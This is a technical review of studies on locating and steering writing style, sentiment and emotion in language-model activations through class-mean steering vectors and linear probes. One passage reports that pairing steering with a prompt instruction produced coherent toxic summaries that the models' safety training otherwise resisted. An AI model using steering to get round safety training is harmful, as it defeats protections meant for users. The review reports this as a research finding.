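# Locating and Steering Writing Style and Other Attributes in Language Model Activations

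## Activations, class averages and linear classifiers

A language model is a program that continues text by calculating how probable each possible next word is. During this calculation, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which differ systematically between kinds of text. If a researcher records the activations for a few hundred formal texts and a few hundred informal ones, the two groups will often have clearly different averages. The researcher can use the difference between the averages to detect formality in new texts, or add it to the activations while the model writes, which may make the output more formal. The same method applies to sentiment, truthfulness or an individual author's style.

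### How a text becomes a vector

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, the vector has 1,600 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector of each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

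hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Fₗ

Here hₗ is a token's vector after layer l, and Aₗ and Fₗ are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward part. The running sum is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that, at any layer, the stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. The additive design matters for steering because a vector that a researcher adds enters the stream in the same way as a layer's output.

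A text of T tokens has T vectors at every layer, and comparing whole texts requires one vector per text. Researchers usually take either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens:

h(x) = h of token T, or h(x) = (1/T) × the sum of h over tokens 1 to T

Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire text. The model also predicts the next word from that vector, so it may carry a lot of information about how the text happens to end. Averaging over all tokens reduces this effect but gives equal weight to the opening tokens, whose vectors reflect little of the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the last token with a maximum taken over all tokens, and found that the last token better separated true from false answers and positive from negative reviews in all three models. Style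 accumulates over a passage, so the better choice for style could be different.

### Centroids, mean differences and probes

Suppose that n texts carry the label c, for example "formal". Their centroid is the average of their vectors:

μ(c) = (1/n) × the sum of h(x) over all texts x with label c

The simplest classifier assigns a new text to the class whose centroid lies nearest, that is, to the c with the smallest distance ‖h(x) − μ(c)‖. With two classes, this rule depends on a single direction. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the two centroids, m for the point halfway between them, and

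Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

for the mean difference. Expanding the squared distances gives

‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2 Δμ · (h − m)

so a text belongs to class 1 exactly when Δμ · (h − m) is positive. (The dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and summing the products.) To take a two-dimensional example, let formal texts average (4, 2) and informal texts (2, 1). The mean difference is (2, 1) and the midpoint is (3, 1.5). A new text at (3.5, 1) gets 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5, which is above zero, and the rule classifies it as formal.

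A linear probe has the same form, but training sets its numbers:

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the score s is high for texts of one class and low for texts of the other. The weights define a direction that generally differs from the mean difference Δμ. Unlike Δμ, which ignores the spread within each class, a trained probe can give less weight to dimensions along which texts with the same label vary widely. This tends to help classification, but Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for classification is not the best one for steering.

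A common measure of such a score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text of class 1 scores above a randomly chosen text of class 0:

AUROC = P( s(x₁) > s(x₀) )

If two formal texts score 5 and 2 and two informal ones score 3 and 1, the formal text scores higher in three of the four formal-informal pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC uses no cut-off between the classes, so a badly placed offset b does not affect it.

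A probe's score means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method (Belinkov, 2021), gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low. Always guessing the most frequent label might do nearly as well, and so might a probe trained on a randomised version of the model. A probe can also memorise its training examples. To detect this, some researchers retrain the probe on random labels, where its score reflects the probe's ability to memorise rather than anything about the model. Linear probes usually do much worse on random labels than on real ones, while more complex classifiers often do not, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

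### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a layer and adds a vector v to the activations there while the model writes:

h′ = h + λv

The steering strength λ sets how far steering moves an activation along v. At λ = 0 nothing changes, and a negative λ reverses the direction. If v is the mean difference Δμ, λ = 1 moves the mean activation of class 0 exactly onto the mean of class 1, since μ₀ + Δμ = μ₁. Each text's activation keeps its offset from the class mean. A strength of 1 may still be too small to change the writing, or it may be too large.

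Values of λ do not carry over between models, because activations are much larger in some models than in others. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore give v a length of one and scale the push to the length of h.

Adding v always changes the score of a probe that points in the same direction, because v · h′ = v · h + λ‖v‖². The score would change even if the output text stayed the same, so evidence that steering works has to come from the text.

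The idea has two precursors. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) searched for a vector that would make the smallest GPT-2 produce a given sentence exactly from an empty prompt, without changing the model's weights. For each sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it step by step to raise the sentence's probability. When they added the vector at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly, with a score above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. Adding it to the initial token vectors gave a score of 34, and adding it just before the output gave 7.

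They then averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews and added the difference between the two averages, multiplied by λ, to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" was unchanged at λ = 1, but the desserts became "very tasty" at 1.5. Steering from positive to negative turned "the taste is excellent!" into a repetitive loop about bitter taste at 1.5 and into "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. High values of λ often led to such repetition. The method was also slow because every sentence needed its own search.

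Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed steering vectors without a search. They ran a model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted the second set from the first and added the scaled result to the activations of a user's prompt. Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With steering, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of continuations with wedding-related words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent. *Activation Addition*, the first version of the same paper, gives typical scaling factors of 3 to 15 and reports that adding the activations of the first prompt alone worked less well than adding the difference. In one test on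 the model OPT, steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

A steering vector computed from one pair of prompts also contains any unrelated differences between them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced averaging over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise, so the steering vector is again the difference between two class means.

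### The assumption of directions

These methods all assume that an attribute corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that "more formal" means a move the same way whatever the text is about. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong version, every concept has such a direction φ, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

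Each weight α measures how strongly one concept is present. The weak version holds only that some concepts work this way. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong version is almost certainly false for current architectures, but there is plenty of evidence that directions approximate some attributes well over a useful range.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports mixed findings. Several models represent sentiment, political leaning and truthfulness along directions. Days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in three other models. Researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, but none between companies and their chief executives, which are mentioned together less often in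 the training data.

How well a linear probe works can depend on how the attribute is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes that distinguished black from white pieces reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes that distinguished "mine" from "yours" reached 99 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a stated model, layer, attribute and dataset. Their overview does not cover writing style, so the linearity assumption needs to be tested separately for style.

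### Reading, use and control

A researcher may want to know whether an attribute can be read at some place in the model, whether the model uses it there, or whether changing it there changes the text. Evidence for one does not settle the others.

It is well documented that a model may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most frequent label. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85 percent accuracy (59 percent by guessing), yet removing this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94 percent. Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut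 it from 94 to 12 percent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance does not prove that the model had no use for the removed information, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

More recent evidence on truthfulness supports the same conclusion. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truthfulness probe for a Gemma model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and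 removing random features flipped 1 percent.

Knowing where a model uses something also does not tell a researcher where to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured which layers carried each fact by disrupting the input, then restoring the activations in one stretch of layers at a time. The researchers then rewrote the facts by editing weights at various layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the measured location of the fact raised this to only 94.8 percent. The numbers do not transfer to steering style, because these were permanent edits to facts and steering is temporary, but they are a good reason to test steering at several layers instead of inferring the best one from a probe.

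### What counts as style

Style covers word choice ("purchase" or "buy"), syntax (long sentences with many clauses or short plain ones), tone (warm, ironic, angry) and structure (how a text opens, orders its points and divides into paragraphs). Researchers use the term loosely. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) counts sentiment and emotion as styles alongside Shakespearean English. Turner and colleagues labelled a vector for conspiracy theories "topic/style", which is reasonable because such a vector changes both what a text is about and how it sounds.

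The difficulty of separating the two follows from the formula for the mean difference. If activations are roughly weighted sums of concept directions, then

Δμ ≈ (difference in average α₁) φ₁ + (difference in average α₂) φ₂ + …

and every concept that is more common in one class than in the other enters the result. Suppose that one author writes about sailing and the contrast set consists of cookery columns. The "style vector" will then contain a sailing direction, and steering with it may put boats into the output. A probe trained on the same texts could identify the author by nautical vocabulary alone and score close to 1. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem as contamination by factors that co-occur in the dataset.

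A contrast set on the same subjects in a different style reduces this kind of content leakage, because the subject terms largely cancel in the subtraction. Collecting more texts by the same author does not help, because a larger sample averages out the quirks of individual texts but not the author's liking for boats, which is present in all of them. Matched contrast sets are hard to find for real authors, and even a perfect match would leave some overlap between style and content, since the vocabulary of law is part of what makes legal prose sound legal.

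## Style vectors for sentiment, emotion and Shakespearean English

Computing a mean difference requires a contrast set, but many styles have no obvious opposite. Negative reviews are a natural contrast to positive ones, but it is unclear what to subtract from surprise. Konen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center subtracted the average of all the other styles in the same dataset. Their March 2024 paper is the founding work on steering style with class averages, and later studies of emotion and of individual authors use its method or compare their own methods with it. Its experiments are old by the field's standards and used Alpaca-7B, which Stanford researchers made in 2023 by training Meta's LLaMA-7B to follow instructions.

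### Subtracting all other styles

For a style s, the style vector at a given layer is

v(s) = μ(s) − μ(all other styles)

With only two styles, such as positive and negative reviews, the style vector is the mean difference Δμ. With six emotions, the vector for joy is the mean activation of the joyful texts minus the mean activation of all texts that express anger, disgust, fear, sadness or surprise. The researcher does not need to know which style the model would have used without steering. The sentence arithmetic of Subramani and colleagues does require that knowledge, so it needs a separate vector for each change from one style to another. For six emotions, it needs 6 × 5 = 30 vectors, whereas Konen and colleagues need six.

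The drawback is that each vector depends on which other styles the dataset contains. Four of the five emotions contrasted with joy are unpleasant, so the joy vector probably includes a general shift from unpleasant to pleasant. In the anger vector, much of the unpleasantness should cancel, because disgust, fear and sadness are also unpleasant. Adding a class of neutral texts to the dataset would change both vectors, even if the joyful and angry texts stayed the same.

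Konen and colleagues built vectors from three English datasets. For sentiment, they used 542,000 Yelp restaurant reviews labeled positive or negative. For emotion, they used about 5,000 of the 58,000 Reddit comments in GoEmotions, which has 27 emotion labels, choosing comments that clearly fit one of the six emotions. For Shakespearean English, they used 18,395 sentences by Shakespeare, each with a modern translation. The Shakespeare data come close to a matched contrast set because both sentences in a pair have the same content, while the reviews and Reddit comments are not paired.

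### Recorded activations and trained vectors

Konen and colleagues also tested whether a method that takes more compute would find better vectors. They used Subramani and colleagues' method of searching for vectors that make the model reproduce a given sentence. They then averaged these vectors by style and subtracted the average of the other styles, as they did with the recorded activations.

The search was slow even though the researchers restricted it to three layers and to sentences of at most 50 characters. On one high-end graphics processor, it took 150 hours each for the Yelp and Shakespeare data and about 100 hours for the emotion data. Recording the activations of every text in a dataset, by comparison, took at most 8 hours. Many of the vectors the search found did not reproduce their sentences well enough to be useful, so the researchers kept 470 per layer for Yelp, 491 for Shakespeare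 and only 89 for the six emotions together.

Recorded activations also distinguished the styles better than trained vectors in most comparisons. For Shakespearean against modern English, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on activations and 0.80 on trained vectors for the same sentences. On the emotion data, however, the probe scored higher on trained vectors (0.82) than on activations (0.74) for the 89 comments that had trained vectors. With all comments, it scored 0.90 on activations. Konen and colleagues caution that the result for the 89 comments may be due to chance, given the small sample.

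The same small sample allows a fairer test of steering. Emotion vectors computed from the activations of only those 89 comments steered poorly on open-ended questions. The answers leaned toward joy whatever the target emotion, and disgust hardly appeared. Part of the advantage of recorded activations therefore comes from using more texts. Recording them takes so little compute that a researcher can average over thousands of texts, which is not feasible with the search.

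### Steering the answers to 99 questions

Konen and colleagues then asked the model 99 questions while adding style vectors at layers 18, 19 and 20. Fifty were factual, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 were subjective, such as "How do you define happiness?" VADER, a program that relies on a list of positive and negative words, scored the answers for sentiment, and a small language model trained to recognise emotions scored them for emotion. As a baseline, the researchers left the activations alone and added a sentence to the prompt asking for the desired style, such as "Write the answer in a positive manner".

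On the subjective questions, sentiment moved in the intended direction as the steering strength λ increased. Steering worked better toward positive sentiment than toward negative, and recorded activations had a stronger effect than trained vectors. Adding a sentence to the prompt barely changed the sentiment scores. Vectors from the full emotion data also clearly raised the score of the target emotion, but prompting was much more effective for emotion than for sentiment. A single fixed sentence given to a small model from 2023 is a weak baseline, and later comparisons with prompting are less favourable to steering.

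Answers to the factual questions hardly changed. Konen and colleagues welcome this because it suggests that steering an assistant's tone will not easily disturb its statements of fact. However, the test is not very sensitive, since a one-line answer about the boiling point of water gives a sentiment classifier almost nothing to score. Nobody checked in this experiment whether the facts were still correct.

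The evidence for Shakespearean English consists of example outputs, without classifier scores. Steered toward modern English (λ = 0.8) and asked to define happiness, the model gave a plain answer about contentment and satisfaction. Steered toward Shakespeare at twice that strength, it described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow". The researchers suggest that modern English needs less strength because the model already writes that way. The Shakespearean answer goes on to have the soul commend itself to God, while the modern answer doesn't mention religion, so using matched sentence pairs did not keep the content fixed. The piety could be considered part of the period's style, but a reader who only wanted old-fashioned wording would consider it a side effect.

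Content leakage is clearer in the Yelp vectors. When steered toward positive sentiment at λ = 1.2, the model answered a question about a typical family's day in 1980 by describing delicious breakfasts, home-made lunches and varied dinners. Both the positive and negative reviews were about restaurants, so the subtraction should have removed much of this shared subject. Some of it evidently remained, perhaps because people praise the food and complain about other things, such as the service.

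Sentiment vectors also changed the events in a story, not just its tone. When asked for a holiday anecdote and steered toward positive sentiment, the model described a relaxing family trip to the beach. When steered toward negative sentiment, it described a beach where strangers shouted racist abuse at the narrator and then attacked them. Both stories have the intended sentiment and are valid answers to the open-ended request.

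The output broke down when the steering strength, λ, was too high. A headphone review became shorter and more enthusiastic at λ = 0.6 and 1.2, and at 1.9 it only repeated the word "great". (The paper labels this example as steering toward negative sentiment, which must be a mistake.) Steering toward sadness at λ = 1 produced a character description that kept repeating "sadly". Konen and colleagues found no general limit for λ, since the breaking point varied with the question and the style.

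These failures also expose a weakness in the scoring. With trained emotion vectors, the classifier scores suggested that steering worked for all emotions except disgust and surprise. When the researchers read the texts, they found that from λ = 0.75 upward most just repeated words associated with the emotion and no longer formed proper sentences. Because a classifier rates a string of "sadly" as very sad, a rising score is weak evidence of successful steering unless someone also measures the quality of the text.

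### How the layers were chosen

Konen and colleagues chose layers 18 to 20 partly because steering with trained vectors worked best there in a preliminary study on a small part of the data. They then trained linear probes on the activations of 10,000 Yelp sentences and took the almost perfect classification at the same three layers as support.

The probes only weakly support the choice to steer at layers 18 to 20. AUROC was already at least 0.97 from layer three onward, so later layers could score no more than 0.03 higher. A probe on an early layer probably needs little more than the presence of words like "delicious" or "rude" to sort restaurant reviews. Combining several layers in one probe improved the results only slightly. The paper chose layers 18 to 20 based on a preliminary steering study, but gives no scores for it. The main experiments all steered at those three layers, so they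 could not test the choice either.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared steering emotion at a narrow band of layers with steering at all layers. The study steered Llama-3.1-8B with directions derived from GoEmotions and used GPT-4o to judge the texts. When only layers 16 and 17 were steered, GPT-4o identified the target emotion in 75 percent of open-ended answers and rated fluency at 4.3 out of 5. When all layers were steered, it identified the emotion in 70 percent and rated fluency at 1.6. In the narrow band, directions computed from mean differences and from probe weights gave practically the same results.

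Steering at all layers did not always ruin the text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues reached 73 percent with a fluency of 4.5 when they steered all layers with a direction derived from sentences written in both a neutral and an emotional version. But on a simpler test, which asked the model to pick its current emotion from a list, the same setting produced the target in only 2 percent of cases, compared with 99 percent for the GoEmotions directions at layers 16 and 17. Vectors for individual authors can fare much worse. When Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) added them at every layer in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, the imitation collapsed.

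One reason for such differences is that the effect of a given λ depends on how many layers are steered. Because the residual stream is a running sum, adding similar vectors at three layers with λ = 1 shifts it by about three style vectors in total. With λ = 0.15 at all 32 layers of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, the shift is about 32 × 0.15 = 4.8 style vectors. This estimate is rough, because style vectors differ in length and direction from layer to layer and later layers transform their input, but it explains why studies that steer at every layer use much smaller values of λ.

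### What human readers noticed

Classifier scores don't show whether people notice the change. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 190 native English speakers in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. The team overlaps with that of the 2024 paper and used the same kind of vector, this time computed from about 54,000 GoEmotions comments, with neutral comments as an additional class. They steered an "uncensored" variant of Llama-3-8B because it had responded best to style vectors in preliminary trials, so other models may be harder to steer.

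The researchers added the vectors at all layers, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. For each of 19 open-ended writing prompts, such as a fairy tale or a comment on a customer's review, the model wrote 48 texts, one for each combination of six emotions and eight strengths. Ten people read all the texts for one prompt in random order. They rated how strongly each text conveyed each of the six emotions and how comprehensible it was, on scales from 0 to 7. Before rating, participants had to identify the dominant emotion in at least three of five test passages. The researchers collected more than 7,000 ratings.

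For five of the six emotions, readers perceived more of the target emotion as the strength increased. The average ratings were:

| Target emotion | λ = 0 | λ = 0.15 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 |

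Steering did not increase surprise, whose rating fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength. A lack of examples cannot be the reason, since the dataset contained 5,839 surprised comments and only 814 fearful ones, and fear was among the emotions that worked best. Surprise may depend more on what happens in a text than on its tone. The class may also be too mixed, because both good and bad news surprise people, and an average over both would have no clear direction.

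Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, because up to that point the texts stayed about as easy to understand as without steering. For disgust, comprehensibility was 5.83 without steering and 5.70 at 0.15, but fell to 4.97 at 0.20 and 2.77 at 0.35. It declined more slowly for anger and fear, to about 4.1 at the highest strength, and very little for joy and sadness. At the recommended strength, the target emotion gains between 0.7 and 1.3 points on a 7-point scale (see table), a mild effect that readers noticed on average. The large increases for disgust and fear came at 0.20 to 0.25, where the texts were already harder to follow. A single setting for all emotions would therefore either steer joy and sadness less strongly than possible or make texts steered toward disgust harder to understand.

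In the statistical analysis, stronger steering also appeared to reduce clarity more noticeably than it increased emotion. Steering strength had an effect size of 0.488 on comprehensibility, 0.291 on perceived disgust and 0.113 on perceived fear. These are values of partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The abstract gives much higher values for disgust and fear, 0.616 and 0.540, but those measure how much ratings depended on which emotion the researchers had targeted. Comparing the effects of strength on clarity and emotion somewhat understates the effect on emotion. The figure for fear, for example, averages over texts steered toward all six emotions, and steering toward joy makes a text less frightening.

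Readers often perceived related emotions as well as the target one. Steering toward anger at full strength raised perceived disgust from 0.70 to 2.68, almost as high as perceived anger. Steering toward disgust also raised anger, and steering toward fear raised sadness. This could mean that the vectors overlap or that ordinary angry writing also expresses some disgust, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

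Readers disagreed a good deal, which the average ratings don't show. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the average of ten readers, it was between 0.71 and 0.87. Steering toward an emotion therefore has a predictable effect on a group of readers, but an individual reader may well miss it.

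Diallo and colleagues also compared the readers with an automatic emotion classifier. Across the eight strengths, the average human rating and the classifier score correlated at 0.97 or more for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. Each correlation is based on only eight pairs of averages, and any two curves that rise together will correlate highly. The classifier's scores for disgust and fear approached their maximum, while the average human rating never reached 5 out of 7. In texts steered toward anger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to more than 0.5. A researcher who relied on the classifier would have concluded that the anger vector mostly produces disgust, whereas readers found slightly more anger. Automatic scores seem good enough to show that a style vector has an effect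 and at roughly which strength, but not exactly what the text conveys.

Like the earlier holiday anecdotes, the example texts raise the question of whether steering changes style or content. Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said, with the facts staying the same. Without steering, the model describes a 1980s family that eats bacon and toast for breakfast and plays Monopoly in the evening. With the anger vector at 0.2, the children wear hand-me-downs because their parents cannot afford new clothes, and the father drinks beer in front of the television. With the sadness vector, the father works long hours in a factory for little pay. The tone of the narration stays fairly level in both steered texts. Much of the emotion comes from the events, so a reader's high rating for sadness does not show that the vector changed the style in this narrow sense.

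### Steering summaries

Unlike a story or an opinion, a summary has a source, so researchers can check whether steering changes its facts as well as its tone. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers in 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They tried to control each summary's topical focus, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

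Braun and colleagues computed each steering vector as the mean difference in last-token activations between paired short texts, using 100 pairs for each attribute (49 for each topic). Another language model wrote the sentiment and readability pairs so that the two texts differed in little besides the target attribute. A sentiment pair had a positive and a negative sentence on the same subject, and a readability pair had a simple and a sophisticated summary of the same invented article. The Yelp data lacked such matched pairs. Braun and colleagues added the vectors at middle to late layers with strengths from −5 to 5, and in most settings had the model summarise 250 articles.

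Topic, sentiment and readability all responded in every model, and steering one of them had little effect on the others as long as the text remained intact. For comparison, the researchers added instructions to the prompt, such as a request for "simple and easy to understand language". The results for the smallest Llama model on news articles were:

| Measure | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for the attribute | Steering, λ = 1 | Steering, λ = 2 |
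|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chosen topic (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Difficulty (US school grade) | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

At λ = 1, steering was about as effective as the prompt. At λ = 2, it was much more effective on sentiment and topic, but readability got worse again, probably because the text was damaged. On 250 summaries steered for readability, an automatic judge rated fluency at 0.98 without steering, 0.93 at λ = 1, 0.69 at 1.5 and 0.45 at 2. Faithfulness to the article fell more slowly, from 0.93 to 0.69. Sentiment steering did less damage in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the summaries stayed about equally close to human-written ones for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Even so, steering clearly outperforms the prompt only at strengths near or beyond the point where quality begins to suffer.

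The summaries deteriorated in two stages. The model first invented facts that suited the target, then fell into repetition. One news article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its statements about flying through Ukrainian airspace after the loss of flight MH17. Steered toward positive sentiment at λ = 1.5, the smallest Llama model wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The sentence is fluent and positive, so neither a fluency test nor a sentiment classifier would flag it.

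To see how common such errors are, Braun and colleagues checked 25 summaries per setting by hand for contradictions of the source. In the smallest Llama model, they found 4 contradictions without steering and 9 or 10 with sentiment steering at a strength of 1.5 in either direction. Steering toward simpler language produced 5, and steering toward more complex language produced 7. The 8-billion-parameter model had 1 contradiction without steering and 3 or 4 with sentiment steering. The samples are small, but the difference between sentiment and readability makes sense, because a summary can use shorter words without changing the facts, while a cheerful summary of bad news almost has to omit or invent something. If that is right, a vector for sentence structure or vocabulary should cause fewer factual errors than a vector for mood.

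Steering had a stronger effect than prompting in small models, but the two were about equally effective in larger ones, because larger models follow instructions better. The abstract's general statement that prompting offers weaker control is therefore too broad. Instructions also had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries. For emotion, Banayeeanzade and colleagues likewise found prompts with examples more effective than steering at comparable fluency. When the model is large and the style is easy to name, there is little reason to steer instead of prompting. Steering still allows the strength of a style to be adjusted continuously, and it can use a collection of texts whose style nobody has managed to describe.

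Braun and colleagues obtained the strongest control by combining steering with a prompt instruction. With a matching instruction, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached average sentiment scores of about 0.5 and −0.5 at steering strengths (λ) of 0.5 and −0.5. Without the instruction, it needed about three times that strength. Only the combination produced toxic summaries that were still coherent. Steering alone had little effect on toxicity below λ = 2, and by that strength the text was already breaking down. An instruction alone rarely worked. The researchers attribute this resistance to the models' safety training. At a given strength, the combination can damage a summary more than steering alone, especially beyond λ = 1, but it is still useful because it requires so little strength.

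They also tried steering only where the model seemed to need it. For each new token, they calculated how far the current activation had moved from one centroid toward the other:

t = (h − μ₀) · Δμ / ‖Δμ‖²

At t = 0, the activation matches the average of the opposite class along one direction, and at t = 1 it matches the average of the target class. The rule skips the steering vector for any token with t greater than 1. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, this reduced the damage to the text but usually weakened control too. For the sentiment of chat summaries, quality improved with no measurable loss of control, while for the readability of scientific summaries the main effect was a loss of control. The rule is based on the assumption that an activation beyond the target average belongs to a text that already has the desired style, although t is calculated along only one direction.

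## Where style can be found: layers, attention heads and neurons

Researchers have so far mostly used trial runs to choose the layers where they add a steering vector, as Konen and colleagues did in choosing layers 18 to 20. Others have looked directly for the parts of a model whose activations vary with style, comparing whole layers, single attention heads or single neurons. Their findings depend a good deal on how they summarised the activations and on what else differed between their texts.

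### Layers

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, cut novels into excerpts of up to 128 tokens and recorded the last token's activation after each of the 16 layers of a small Llama model. They trained linear probes to tell George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. The probes did poorly on very short excerpts and at early layers, but their accuracy rose above 90 percent with longer excerpts and deeper layers. Three other small models and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

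The rise with depth comes partly from using the last token. The excerpts stop at arbitrary points, so the last token may be a comma or half a word, and its vector takes several layers to reflect the rest of the passage.

Results differ when activations are averaged over all tokens. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied ModernBERT, an encoder, which turns text into vectors but does not generate text. They trained linear probes to predict measurable features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words like "the", from the average activation at each layer. These features were about equally readable at every layer. The probes did best on average word length, explaining up to 58 percent of the variation. It makes sense that such features are readable early, because each token's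 initial vector already identifies the word or punctuation mark. Probe accuracy at each layer therefore depends on how the activations are summarised as well as on the model.

### Separating style from subject and memory

Sarfati and colleagues left names in the text and tested their probes on other excerpts from the same novels. A probe could therefore recognise *Silas Marner* by the name Silas, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of style. Their main argument for style is that when a classifier trained on 13 novels made mistakes, it mostly confused books by the same author. The confusion rate was 45.6 percent between Hawthorne's two novels and 3.3 percent between those and novels by others. For Woolf, the figures were 44.8 and 2.1 percent, and for Austen 37.5 and 1.5 percent.

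Shared subject matter could explain some of this, since Austen's novels are all about courtship among the English gentry. Melville's *Moby Dick* and *Pierre*, a whaling voyage and a family drama, have much less in common, and their confusion rate was only 6.6 percent. A test with French novels also points to content. A probe trained to distinguish Flaubert from Hugo in French reached 79 percent, and the same probe reached 82 percent on English translations, which change the wording but keep the characters and plot.

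The study's best control used new fiction, which the Llama model cannot have memorised. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both wrote in a 19th-century style on the same six topics, and linear probes could still identify which model had written an excerpt. The two models may, however, have favoured different names and settings.

In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) dealt with the problem by withholding one whole novel per author for testing. They used 81 novels by 27 authors and trained language models to name the author of a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. On the withheld novels, the two largest models still did about 6.5 times better than guessing. All methods did worse on these novels than on new sentences from novels they had been trained on, so part of what they had learned was specific to individual books.

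Memorisation varied greatly between models. Before any training on the task, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters named the author of 33 percent of the sentences, and of 88 percent of those by Dickens. It did better on authors with long Wikipedia pages, which suggests it had seen the famous novels many times. Flan-T5 XL, the other large model, named the author of only one sentence in the test set, so its later success on withheld novels is better evidence of style.

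The two studies got different results when they shuffled words. Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each excerpt, and the probes still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97 percent accuracy. When Hicke and Mimno shuffled the words of their test sentences, Flan-T5 XL did worse than a simple classifier that only counts words. The tasks were very different, though. Vocabulary and names are enough to tell two known novels apart, but they help less with 27 authors and an unfamiliar book. Hicke and Mimno also trained their models only on normal sentences, so some of the drop may have occurred because shuffled text was new to them.

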